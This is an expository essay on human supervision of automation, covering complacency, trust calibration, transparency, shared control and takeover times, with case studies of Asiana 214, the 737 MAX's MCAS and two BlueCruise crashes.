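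Cox answered criticism of the autothrottle by pointing out that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. Thirty years of use is good evidence that crews could land safely with it, but weaker evidence that they understood it. Many of the 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could go dormant. Informa Markets reports that more experienced 777 pilots called the problem the "FLCH Trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change. An Asiana instructor who had run into it several times had warned his students about it, including the pilot of flight 214.

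The crew could have saved the aircraft without understanding HOLD. Cox thinks they would have landed safely if they had pushed the thrust up to its normal setting at 500 feet, and he wants pilots to correct the flight path first and work out later why the automation did not do what they expected. Detecting the problem late therefore did more harm than misdiagnosing it. Fatigue, the pilot's worry about landing without electronic guidance to the runway, and confusion over who should abandon the landing also contributed, so we cannot tell from this accident how much of the delay came from being out of the loop.

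### The automation conundrum

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots had learned to rely on systems that nearly always worked. In 2017 Endsley generalised this problem as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and capable that automation is, the less its operators know about the situation and the worse prepared they are to take over. Operators have less reason to monitor a system that rarely fails, and less to do as it handles more of the work.

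Despite the conundrum, better automation can still reduce accidents. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error in one run out of 100, and its operator catches nine errors in ten. One run in 1,000 then ends badly. If engineers improve the machine so that it errs once in 1,000 runs, but the operator now catches only half the errors, one run in 2,000 ends badly. Even if the operator missed every error, the accident rate would be one in 1,000, the same as before the improvement.

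A smaller improvement to the machine can make the whole system more dangerous. If the machine errs once in 200 runs and the operator's success again falls to half, one run in 400 ends badly. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a mistake a designer could make. A designer who assumed that the operator would still catch nine errors in ten would expect one bad run in 10,000 after the first improvement, when the actual rate would be five times higher.

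### The lumberjack dispute

The main statistical evidence for such a trade-off is the meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised. Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, who published it in 2014, were looking for a pattern they called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

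Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result. It counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
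|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but individual experiments varied. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. One of the two in which it rose was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested 30 people on a dynamic control task. Performance after a failure in that study was also almost unrelated to the degree of automation.

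The meta-analysis also found a much stronger pattern in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. The correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. If this pattern holds, designers could follow a useful rule that the machine should interpret the situation and a person should choose what to do. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both, including *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came from the Berlin laboratory where Onnasch worked. The rule is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's account of passivity, but two experiments are too few to support an estimate as precise as −0.90.

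Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerised procedure system helped crews to test the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others and had better situation awareness on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

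Onnasch and two of her co-authors on the meta-analysis were among those who replied. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made the main objection that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas in this experiment the plant's valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. This is a good objection to the experiment as a test of the model, but the result still matters to plant designers because operators have to deal with faults in both the plant and the automation.

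The reply also questioned the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which plant parameters were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

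Two other objections are less convincing. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these self-ratings deserved more weight. But the research behind Endsley's ironies of AI found that people judge their own situation awareness badly. The reply also warned that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a real difference. That is true, but the meta-analysis had a similar weakness, because it counted every non-significant difference as a tie, however few people took part.

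Another realistic study, Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation*, gives Jamieson and Skraaning some support. In railway signalling, workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption. At the highest level of automation, performance varied least between participants. But disrupted traffic, like a stuck valve, is not a failure of the automation.

An experiment to decide between the two sides would put professional crews in a full simulator with several degrees of automation. On rare occasions the procedure system would fail, either by stopping or by recommending a wrong step. The researchers would score routine and failure runs on the same scale and ask crews about the current state of the plant, such as whether a particular valve was open. They would need enough crews to detect any drop in performance large enough to matter. If the crews with the most automation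 did best in routine runs and worst after failures, the lumberjack effect would hold for professionals. If they did no worse than the other crews after failures, the effect would probably be limited to simpler tasks or less experienced people. The experiment should also include a run like flight 214, in which every component works as designed and the crew misunderstands one of them.

Even a clear result might not end the argument. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in an earlier reply to Kaber that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather build design principles from observations of particular systems than derive predictions from a general law. Until somebody runs a better test, the lumberjack effect is a reasonable warning about what may happen when automation fails.

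### Drivers, AI aids and machines that learn

Ordinary drivers of partly automated cars have to monitor a machine, usually with far less training than pilots or plant operators receive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, undertook a meta-analysis because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but the evidence was inconsistent. Some had found an unsuitable level of workload, while others had found a level similar to manual driving.

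Researchers cannot tell from eye movements alone how aware these drivers are. A driver may look at the road and, like Endsley and Kiris's participants, take in the facts without working out what they mean. *Looks Fine to Me* describes inattentive reviewers of AI agents' work, and the same could be true of them.

Machines that learn are harder to keep track of, because their past behaviour is a weaker guide to what they will do next. A 777 pilot who understood HOLD could keep relying on that knowledge because the logic was fixed. Suppose a driver-assistance system has taken the same bend 300 times without an error. By a standard statistical rule, the driver can be 95% confident that it errs there less than once in 100 passes, provided that the next pass is like the others. If the manufacturer then retrains the lane-detection software, those 300 passes are evidence only about the old version.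 A change in the road can have a similar effect. Temporary yellow markings, for example, may look trivial to the driver but be unlike anything in the training data.

Uneventful trips encourage drivers to look less often, even though they ought to look more closely after an update. When something odd happens, an operator with a conventional controller has to decide whether the fault is in the plant, in a fixed set of rules or in their own actions. An operator with a controller that learns also has to consider whether it has changed its response to a situation it used to handle well, even if nothing else has changed since the day before.

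## Trust, reliance and what the machine shows its operator

How closely an operator watches a machine depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the operator then does, such as leaving the autopilot on. Some researchers have blurred this distinction by defining trust as an intention or an action.

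In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. A plant operator who trusts an automatic controller may still run the process by hand because there is no time to switch the controller on. Another may distrust it but leave it running because three alarms need attention. A researcher who judged trust only by what the two operators did would wrongly conclude that the second trusted the controller more.

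Over-reliance means depending on a machine for more than it can do. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-reliance means refusing help that would have improved the result. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) gives the example of a driver who distrusts an automated car and keeps control although the car would drive more safely.

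Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a machine and how reliable the machine is. Lee and See use the term for the match between the person's attitude of trust and the machine's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Under either definition, raising trust helps only people who trusted the machine too little.

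### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency here means watching a machine too little on the unjustified assumption that all is well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented the first experimental evidence of how it harms performance. They tested 40 people in a simple flight simulation. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure in detail, as used with 24 adults.

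Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved off centre. Usually the computer lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

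For one group the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. For the second group it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people with the varying computer caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate stayed low for people with the constant computer. When the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still detected fewer faults than the varying group.

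People were not significantly more attentive to a constant computer that missed seven faults in each block, nearly half the total, than to one that missed two. High reliability therefore cannot explain the neglect. Parasuraman's group thought that people form an opinion of a machine when they first use it and have no reason to revise it while the machine's behaviour stays the same.

When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied, so the effect depends on divided attention. With all three tasks to do, people with the varying computer caught more failures without doing any worse at tracking or fuel management, so the others probably had attention to spare. "Complacency" may therefore be a fair word, even though the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks. The failure rates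 were far higher than in real equipment. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could do harm even at reliabilities of 99% to 100%, but that was an extrapolation from a machine that missed at least one fault in eight.

Hiring operators who are sceptical of automation would not obviously help. Lee and See cite a related experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their general trust in automation detected 53.4% of the failures of a machine whose reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they call for more research.

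*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026) describes automation bias as deferring to a machine even though other evidence contradicts it. A person with this bias may have looked at that evidence, whereas a complacent operator does not look. In one flight simulator study, all the pilots who received a false automatic alert to shut down an engine did so. In an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. An airline that relied on these interviews would have badly misjudged what its pilots would do.

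### When checking pays

Suppose a machine that processes payments gets one in 1,000 wrong. An employee who earns $40 an hour can check a payment in 30 seconds, at a cost of about 33 cents, and a careful check catches nine errors in ten. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to many kinds of work, including approving an AI agent's actions one by one.

If the employee checks 100 payments a day, they will find no errors in about 64% of five-day weeks, despite spending more than four hours a week checking. They will therefore see little evidence that the work is worthwhile. Each check costs 33 cents and has a 0.09% chance of catching an error, so checking saves money if an average error costs more than about $370. If an average error costs $10,000, each check prevents $9 in losses on average.

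The calculation assumes that the employee stays attentive. If months of finding nothing reduce the share of errors the employee catches from nine in ten to one in ten, the check is worth its cost only when an error would cost more than about $3,300. The employer pays the same wages and may believe it has the same protection.

Checking selectively can be much cheaper. Suppose 5% of the payments are unusual, for instance because the recipient is new, and half of all the errors occur among them. With a careful check, the break-even points are as follows:

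| Payments checked | Errors per 1,000 payments | Error cost above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | $370 |
| The unusual 5% | 10 | $37 |
| The ordinary 95% | About 0.5 | $700 |

If an error costs $200, the company should check the unusual payments and leave the rest alone. But it has to know which payments are unusual, and a machine may fail on ones that look ordinary to a person. Checking a small random sample of the rest would show whether the company was checking the right ones.

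An employer can also give the checker more to find. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, so screeners regularly see a threat even if no passenger brings one. A company could similarly plant known errors among its payments, to keep the checker in practice and measure how many errors the checker misses.

The same 99.9% can lead to under-reliance if the machine gives warnings. Suppose a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a warning system detects every hazard but also gives a false alarm in one safe case out of 1,000. The system is right 99.9% of the time, yet about ten of every eleven alarms are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the "cry-wolf" effect, where frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the system's advice. Designers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system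 will then miss more hazards. To judge how much to rely on such a system, the operator needs to know how often an alarm is real and how often silence means there is no hazard, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

### Reliability that varies

A person's trust can match a machine's average reliability, yet the person may still rely on the machine at the wrong moments. Lee and See therefore use other measures of appropriate trust alongside calibration. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is whether the person trusts each function of the machine separately, and temporal specificity is whether trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

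A coding assistant might get 99% of routine edits right but only 80% of edits involving time zones. If one edit in 20 involves time zones, it gets about 98% right overall. A user who expected 98% accuracy on every edit would be right on average, but would overestimate its accuracy on time-zone edits by 18 percentage points. Experience would correct this slowly, because only about five in 100 edits would involve time zones. On average one of those five would be wrong, and the user might blame bad luck.

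Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base trust: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Operators of a conventional controller can draw on all three, but users of an opaque learning system depend mainly on performance. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile, and an update to the system weakens information about past performance more than it weakens the other two kinds.

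Tan and colleagues call one form of the problem silent reliability degradation. The machine gets worse without any sign that its state has changed, and operators have to infer the drop from a few scattered errors while they work. Suppose an update raises the error rate from one in 1,000 actions to one in 100. A user who checked every action would see one error, on average, in the next 100. A single error would be weak evidence of a change, because the old version would also make at least one error in about 10% of such runs. A user who checked only every tenth action would need about 1,000 actions, on average, to see one error.

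Previous trust probably slows the adjustment further. *Trust Calibration in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* reports evidence that a person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next. This is sensible with a stable machine, since one mistake should not cancel a long good record. But after an update, it may lead people to judge the new version by the old one's record. Most studies of how trust changes have used machines with constant reliability, so there is less evidence about how quickly people adjust when reliability changes. Until there is more evidence, companies have good reason to announce updates and publish separate error rates for the tasks where they expect performance to differ.

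### What transparency does for an operator

Transparency is how far a machine lets its operator see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It could improve calibration by giving operators evidence besides past results. One of the two best-known models of transparency, by Jessie Chen and colleagues, has three levels that correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. For a drone carrying blood samples to a hospital, a level 1 display might show that the drone is following the river. Level 2 would add the reason, heavy rain on the direct route. Level 3 would add the software's forecast, such as arrival in 12 minutes with a one-in-five chance that a low battery will force an early landing.

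Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, cite research from 2016 and 2018 in which systems designed on this model improved performance and awareness and increased trust, without adding to workload. The workload result is encouraging because reading the extra information could have given operators more to do. The increase in trust is an improvement if operators had been rejecting good recommendations, but it could do harm if the machine was often wrong.

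Studies of driving test calibration more directly, because the risk changes along the road and a driver's reliance should change with it. He, Kanaan and Donmez compared two displays for automated cars. One showed takeover requests and the automation's current capability, and the other also showed the surrounding traffic. With the first display, drivers relied more on the automation but became worse at anticipating events on the road. With the second, they anticipated events better and relied on the automation more appropriately. A display that reports only the machine's capability may lead drivers to stop watching the road.

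Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), at Zhejiang University in China, reached a compatible result in *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context*. They used a panel inside the car to show drivers what was around the car and what was likely to happen next. Drivers' trust matched the risk of the situation only when the panel gave both kinds of information, and the panel did not make driving less safe. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the group's work, describes the in-car display as showing what the car's AI perceives, understands and predicts, so that drivers can adjust their reliance to conditions such as traffic density.

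In both studies, the useful information was about the road, so drivers could check it by looking through the windscreen. If the panel showed an empty lane where the driver saw a motorcycle, the driver would know at once not to rely on the car there. Somebody who asks an AI model to summarise 400 pages they have not read has no similar way to check the summary. The driving results therefore support transparency most strongly where operators can compare the display with another source of information.

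### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can persuade people to accept more of an AI system's recommendations without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 70% of both the right and the wrong ones. An explanation that raised both rates to 90% would lead the user to accept 16 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. The user would probably report more trust, and average performance might improve. But if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the explanation would do more harm than good.

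In one study of medical decision aids, users were more likely to follow advice displayed prominently, whether or not it was correct, although another study found prominence less important. More detail on the screen has also made users of these aids readier to accept their recommendations. But users who knew how an aid reached its recommendations tended to adjust their reliance accordingly, which reduced automation bias. A useful explanation has to give people grounds for rejecting the advice as well as for accepting it.

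According to the 2025 chapter by Gao and colleagues, users want explanations to give practical information rather than technical details or probabilities, and a few causes rather than a complete list. They also want to know why the machine chose one action instead of another. For example, a controller who expected aircraft to land from the east needs to know that the wind has changed, and would gain little from a list of all 40 variables used in the calculation. When time is short, a picture of a vehicle's planned path works better than a written explanation.

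Transparency can also cause under-reliance. The chapter cites research suggesting that people who see a machine perform only simple functions may assume it can do nothing more, and stop trying to work with it on harder tasks.

A car's explanation may be wrong even when its action is right. For example, it could brake correctly for a pedestrian while its display gives a parked lorry as the reason. Kaufman (2025) includes an experiment on how errors in a car's explanations affect people's comfort, reliance and confidence in the driving. In Lee and See's terms, a passenger whose trust has high functional specificity would trust the display less after such an error, but would not necessarily trust the brakes less. The error might still be a reason to doubt the braking, if the software had confused the two objects and braked correctly by luck.

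AI models that answer in ordinary language can explain themselves at any length. Endsley's warning about fluent answers also applies to these explanations, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The 2026 paper on decision support under risk covers AI agents in settings where people have several sources of information and little time. A long explanation is a poor aid there, because reading it takes time the person could have used to consult another source.

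A stated confidence is shorter and easier to test. If an AI model attaches 90% confidence to 200 answers and 180 of them are right, its confidence is accurate on average. But a model that attached 90% to every answer could pass this test without helping users decide which answers to check. It would be more useful if it attached 99% to 150 answers and 63% to the other 50, and was right about that often in each group. It would still get 180 right, but a user who checked only the second group would find 18 or 19 of the 20 errors in a quarter of the time. A company would have to repeat the test for each new version and each kind of task.

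## Sharing control and handing it back to a person

An operator who rightly doubts a machine still has to correct it, and the design of the controls can make that easy or nearly impossible. Under shared control, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time. In a takeover, the person has to resume a task the machine has been doing. A driver may experience both on one trip. Xu (2021), in *User Centered Design (VI)*, describes driver and car as co-drivers who divide the driving by time and by authority, and warns that a failure of communication, trust or emergency handover between them could cause an accident.

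### Blending, force and authority

The simplest way to share control is to average the two commands:

u = (1 − α)·u_person + α·u_machine

Here u is the steering angle that reaches the road wheels, u_person and u_machine are the two inputs, and α is the machine's share. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does.

Blending works well when the driver and the machine are carrying out roughly the same maneuver. If the driver steers 10 degrees left in a bend and the machine steers 8, every value of α gives an angle between 8 and 10 degrees. At α = 0.7, blending also reduces a 2-degree wobble of the driver's hand to 0.6 degrees.

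Now suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, with room to pass on both sides. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 5 degrees right. Counting right as positive, with α = 0.7:

u = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = +0.5

The car turns half a degree right and hits the obstacle, although either of them would have missed it alone.

Changing α may not help. If the car needs at least 4 degrees of steering in either direction to get past, it passes on the left when α is 0.4 or less and on the right when α is about 0.93 or more. It crashes at every value in between, including the even split of 0.5. The driver could steer harder, but at α = 0.7 would have to steer 25 degrees left to turn the wheels 4 degrees left. Averaging fails here because the safe angles lie on both sides of an unsafe range. The same problem can occur at an amber light. If the driver brakes while the machine accelerates,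 the combined input could leave the car in the middle of the junction.

Another method lets the driver feel the machine's input as a force. A motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so a driver steering left feels the wheel pull right if the machine is steering right. Opposite forces can still cancel out and keep the car going straight. But the driver feels the disagreement at once, and can override the motor if the engineers have limited its force enough for a person to overcome it.

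Some lane-keeping systems yield to a light push on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on this design. The car stays less precisely centered in its lane, but drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This benefit disappears if they take their hands off the wheel.

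A third possibility is to let either the driver or the automation overrule the other. Many cars let the driver override the automation by steering or pressing a pedal, while automatic emergency braking acts when the driver has not. In the obstacle example, the car would steer either 10 degrees left or 5 degrees right, and would miss the obstacle either way. But the designer has to decide in advance which one should prevail, and will sometimes choose the one that is wrong.

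Speed assistance can use either force or authority to keep a car within the speed limit. One version pushes back against the accelerator when the car exceeds the limit, but the driver can press through the resistance. Another limits the speed electronically, and the driver cannot override it. The second version is safer if the car has read the speed limit correctly, but worse if it has applied a side road's limit on the motorway.

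### MCAS and the limits of an off switch

Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved a conflict of authority between the pilots and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down. As originally designed, MCAS activated when a single sensor showed the wing meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle, although the aircraft had two such sensors. On both flights, the sensor wrongly showed too steep an angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

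The pilots pulled back on the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the rear of the tailplane. MCAS moved the whole tailplane, which is larger and can overpower the elevators. The aerodynamic effects of the two inputs added up, much as the commands do in the blending rule, except that nobody had chosen an α. The pilots could see the cockpit trim wheels turning, but these also turn in normal flight.

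Pilots could interrupt MCAS by using thumb switches on the control column to move the tailplane back, but MCAS could move it again five seconds after they released the switches. If MCAS moved the tailplane 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moved it back 2, after six rounds the tailplane would be 3 degrees from where it started, even though the pilot had responded every time. On Lion Air flight 610, the first to crash, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

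Formally, the pilots had final authority, because they could use two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tailplane. To use the switches in time, they had to recognise what was wrong, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the second to crash, used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

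Boeing's redesign of MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, lets the system act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and limits its force to what pilots can counter with the column. These changes restrict what MCAS can do instead of relying on the crew to override it. The Ethiopian crew used the off switch and still could not recover the aircraft, so an off switch alone may not achieve Xu's reasonable aim of keeping people in final control of automated cars.

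### The steps of a takeover

A driver with an SAE level 3 car can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between this request and the point where the car reaches something it cannot handle. Suppose the driver is reading email when the car asks for help with a lorry that has broken down in its lane. The driver has to go through six steps:

| Step | What the driver should do | What can go wrong |
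|---|---|---|
| Notice | Recognise the chime as a takeover request | Takes it for a phone notification |
| Look | Turn from the email to the road | Reads the message on the dashboard first |
| Understand | See that the lorry is stationary and a car is passing on the left | Assumes the lorry is moving slowly |
| Decide | Brake and stay in the lane | Chooses the lane with the passing car |
| Act | Press the brake firmly | Brakes too gently or jerks the wheel |
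| Stabilise | Slow down smoothly and keep the car straight | Overcorrects and swerves |

Takeover time is hard to define because the steps overlap. A driver can grab the wheel while still working out what is ahead. Some researchers measure takeover time up to when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button to resume driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measure it up to the first deliberate input, usually a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%. They prefer this because the time people need to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex.

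Even the stricter definition stops timing at the fifth step. A driver who jerks the wheel 3 degrees before understanding the scene gets a better time than one who looks first and then brakes correctly. The measure also does not cover whether the car was under control two seconds later.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in the largest meta-analysis of takeover time. Liang and colleagues report that the mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. That average is based on roughly 520 means, each from one experimental condition, so it describes a typical experiment better than a typical driver, and individual drivers varied more than the range suggests.

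Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers on real roads, reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably test drivers, who are paid to watch the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who were under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The researchers recommended reporting the whole distribution, because a few very slow drivers matter more for safety than the average does.

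How quickly drivers take back control also depends on the situation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. Older drivers were about as fast as young ones in that experiment but slower in another, where both groups had been reading. Drivers watching a video responded to a visual signal in 2.42 seconds, and in 1.88 when the signal also included vibration.

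Körber's drivers had a time budget of 7 seconds, a common choice in this research, and took over in 3.52 seconds on average. But takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in heavy traffic followed a lognormal distribution, which is standard for such data, about one driver in 90 would still not have responded when the 7 seconds ran out.

Drivers also need time to complete the manoeuvre after their first input. Li and colleagues found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds for this to keep collisions below the study's limit. By the same calculation, about six in ten of Körber's drivers would have had less than 4 seconds left of a 7-second budget. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different experiments.

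Time pressure makes people act sooner. Gold and colleagues tested drivers at 120 km/h with either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. Drivers given 5 seconds took over in 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 for those given 7. Reaction time alone is a misleading measure of which warning is better, because the drivers given 5 seconds had only 97 metres left when they acted, compared with 137 metres for the others. To stop in that distance, they would have had to brake about 40% harder.

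Zhang's meta-analysis also found, across many studies, that drivers given more time took over more slowly but better. Hurried drivers tend to overreact and may act before they understand the scene. Gold found that drivers' awareness of the situation was low even when they had 7 seconds.

Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues at 60 km/h, increasing the time budget from 3 seconds to 15 lengthened the average takeover by only about one second, from 2.07 to 3.08. If a request comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong ahead and take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect a moderate time budget to work best, and they suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer.

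They estimate that the buffer should be two to three times the takeover time. This estimate is weak, because they obtained it by subtracting takeover times from the budgets that earlier studies recommended. Most of those studies tested only two or three budgets, and several recommended the longest. The studies also differed in how they defined a good takeover. Some counted a large safety margin as a success even if the driver had to brake abruptly to achieve it, while others counted abrupt braking as a fault.

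Predicting the takeover time is also difficult. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on 519 of the averages from Zhang's meta-analysis, using 18 variables such as age, urgency and the type of signal. Such a model can predict the average takeover time for a group of drivers, but a car needs a prediction for its own driver at a particular moment, such as at night after two hours on the road.

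No model of the driver can solve the further problem that some hazards are detected too late to give the driver much warning. A car can give ten seconds' warning of the end of a motorway because the end is marked on its map, but if its sensors detect an obstacle half a second before impact, it can give at most half a second's warning.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system for mapped highways, is an SAE level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles within eight days of each other, killing three people in total. In both crashes, the NTSB found no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car.

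| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 9:48 p.m., dry and lit highway, little traffic | 3:16 a.m., dry highway, work zone |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45) |
| Obstacle | A Honda in the centre lane | A Hyundai behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane |
| People killed | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stationary cars |
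| Longest clear view | 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds | 524 feet, or about 5 seconds |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Ford driver's condition | Police found no signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol nearly twice the legal standard or more |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash, and none of his three glances at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. He told the police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". A driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, so it was possible to see it and react.

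Brief looks are particularly ineffective when people don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed even obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens found that people took about 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

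At 74.7 mph a car covers about 110 feet a second. During Zhang's average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, it travels 298 feet (91 metres) before the driver begins to brake or steer. Hard braking to a stop takes roughly another 210 feet. To stop in time, the San Antonio driver would therefore have had to start responding about 500 feet from the Honda, or 4.6 seconds before impact. All three of his recorded looks at the road came later than that. He might still have changed lanes or slowed down enough to save the other driver's life.

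Zhang's figure also depends on something prompting the driver to take over. The surviving data show no takeover request from this car. Its driver monitor logged no alert in the last five seconds, but the module that should have recorded any warning to resume control stored nothing about the crash. The Philadelphia car's module worked and recorded no such warning. At level 2, drivers have to notice the problem themselves, so the takeover may never begin.

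The San Antonio driver got an alert eight seconds before impact, when he was about 880 feet from a car stopped in his lane. He had enough distance to stop, but the alert only told him to look at the road and didn't warn him about the car.

A deliberate compromise explains why the cars did not brake. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped car, and Ford did not want cars to brake suddenly for no reason on a fast road. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Drivers could use hands-free BlueCruise at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph they had to avoid stationary vehicles themselves, with only whatever help emergency braking might give.

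Emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. It assigned the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and braking required a 5. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

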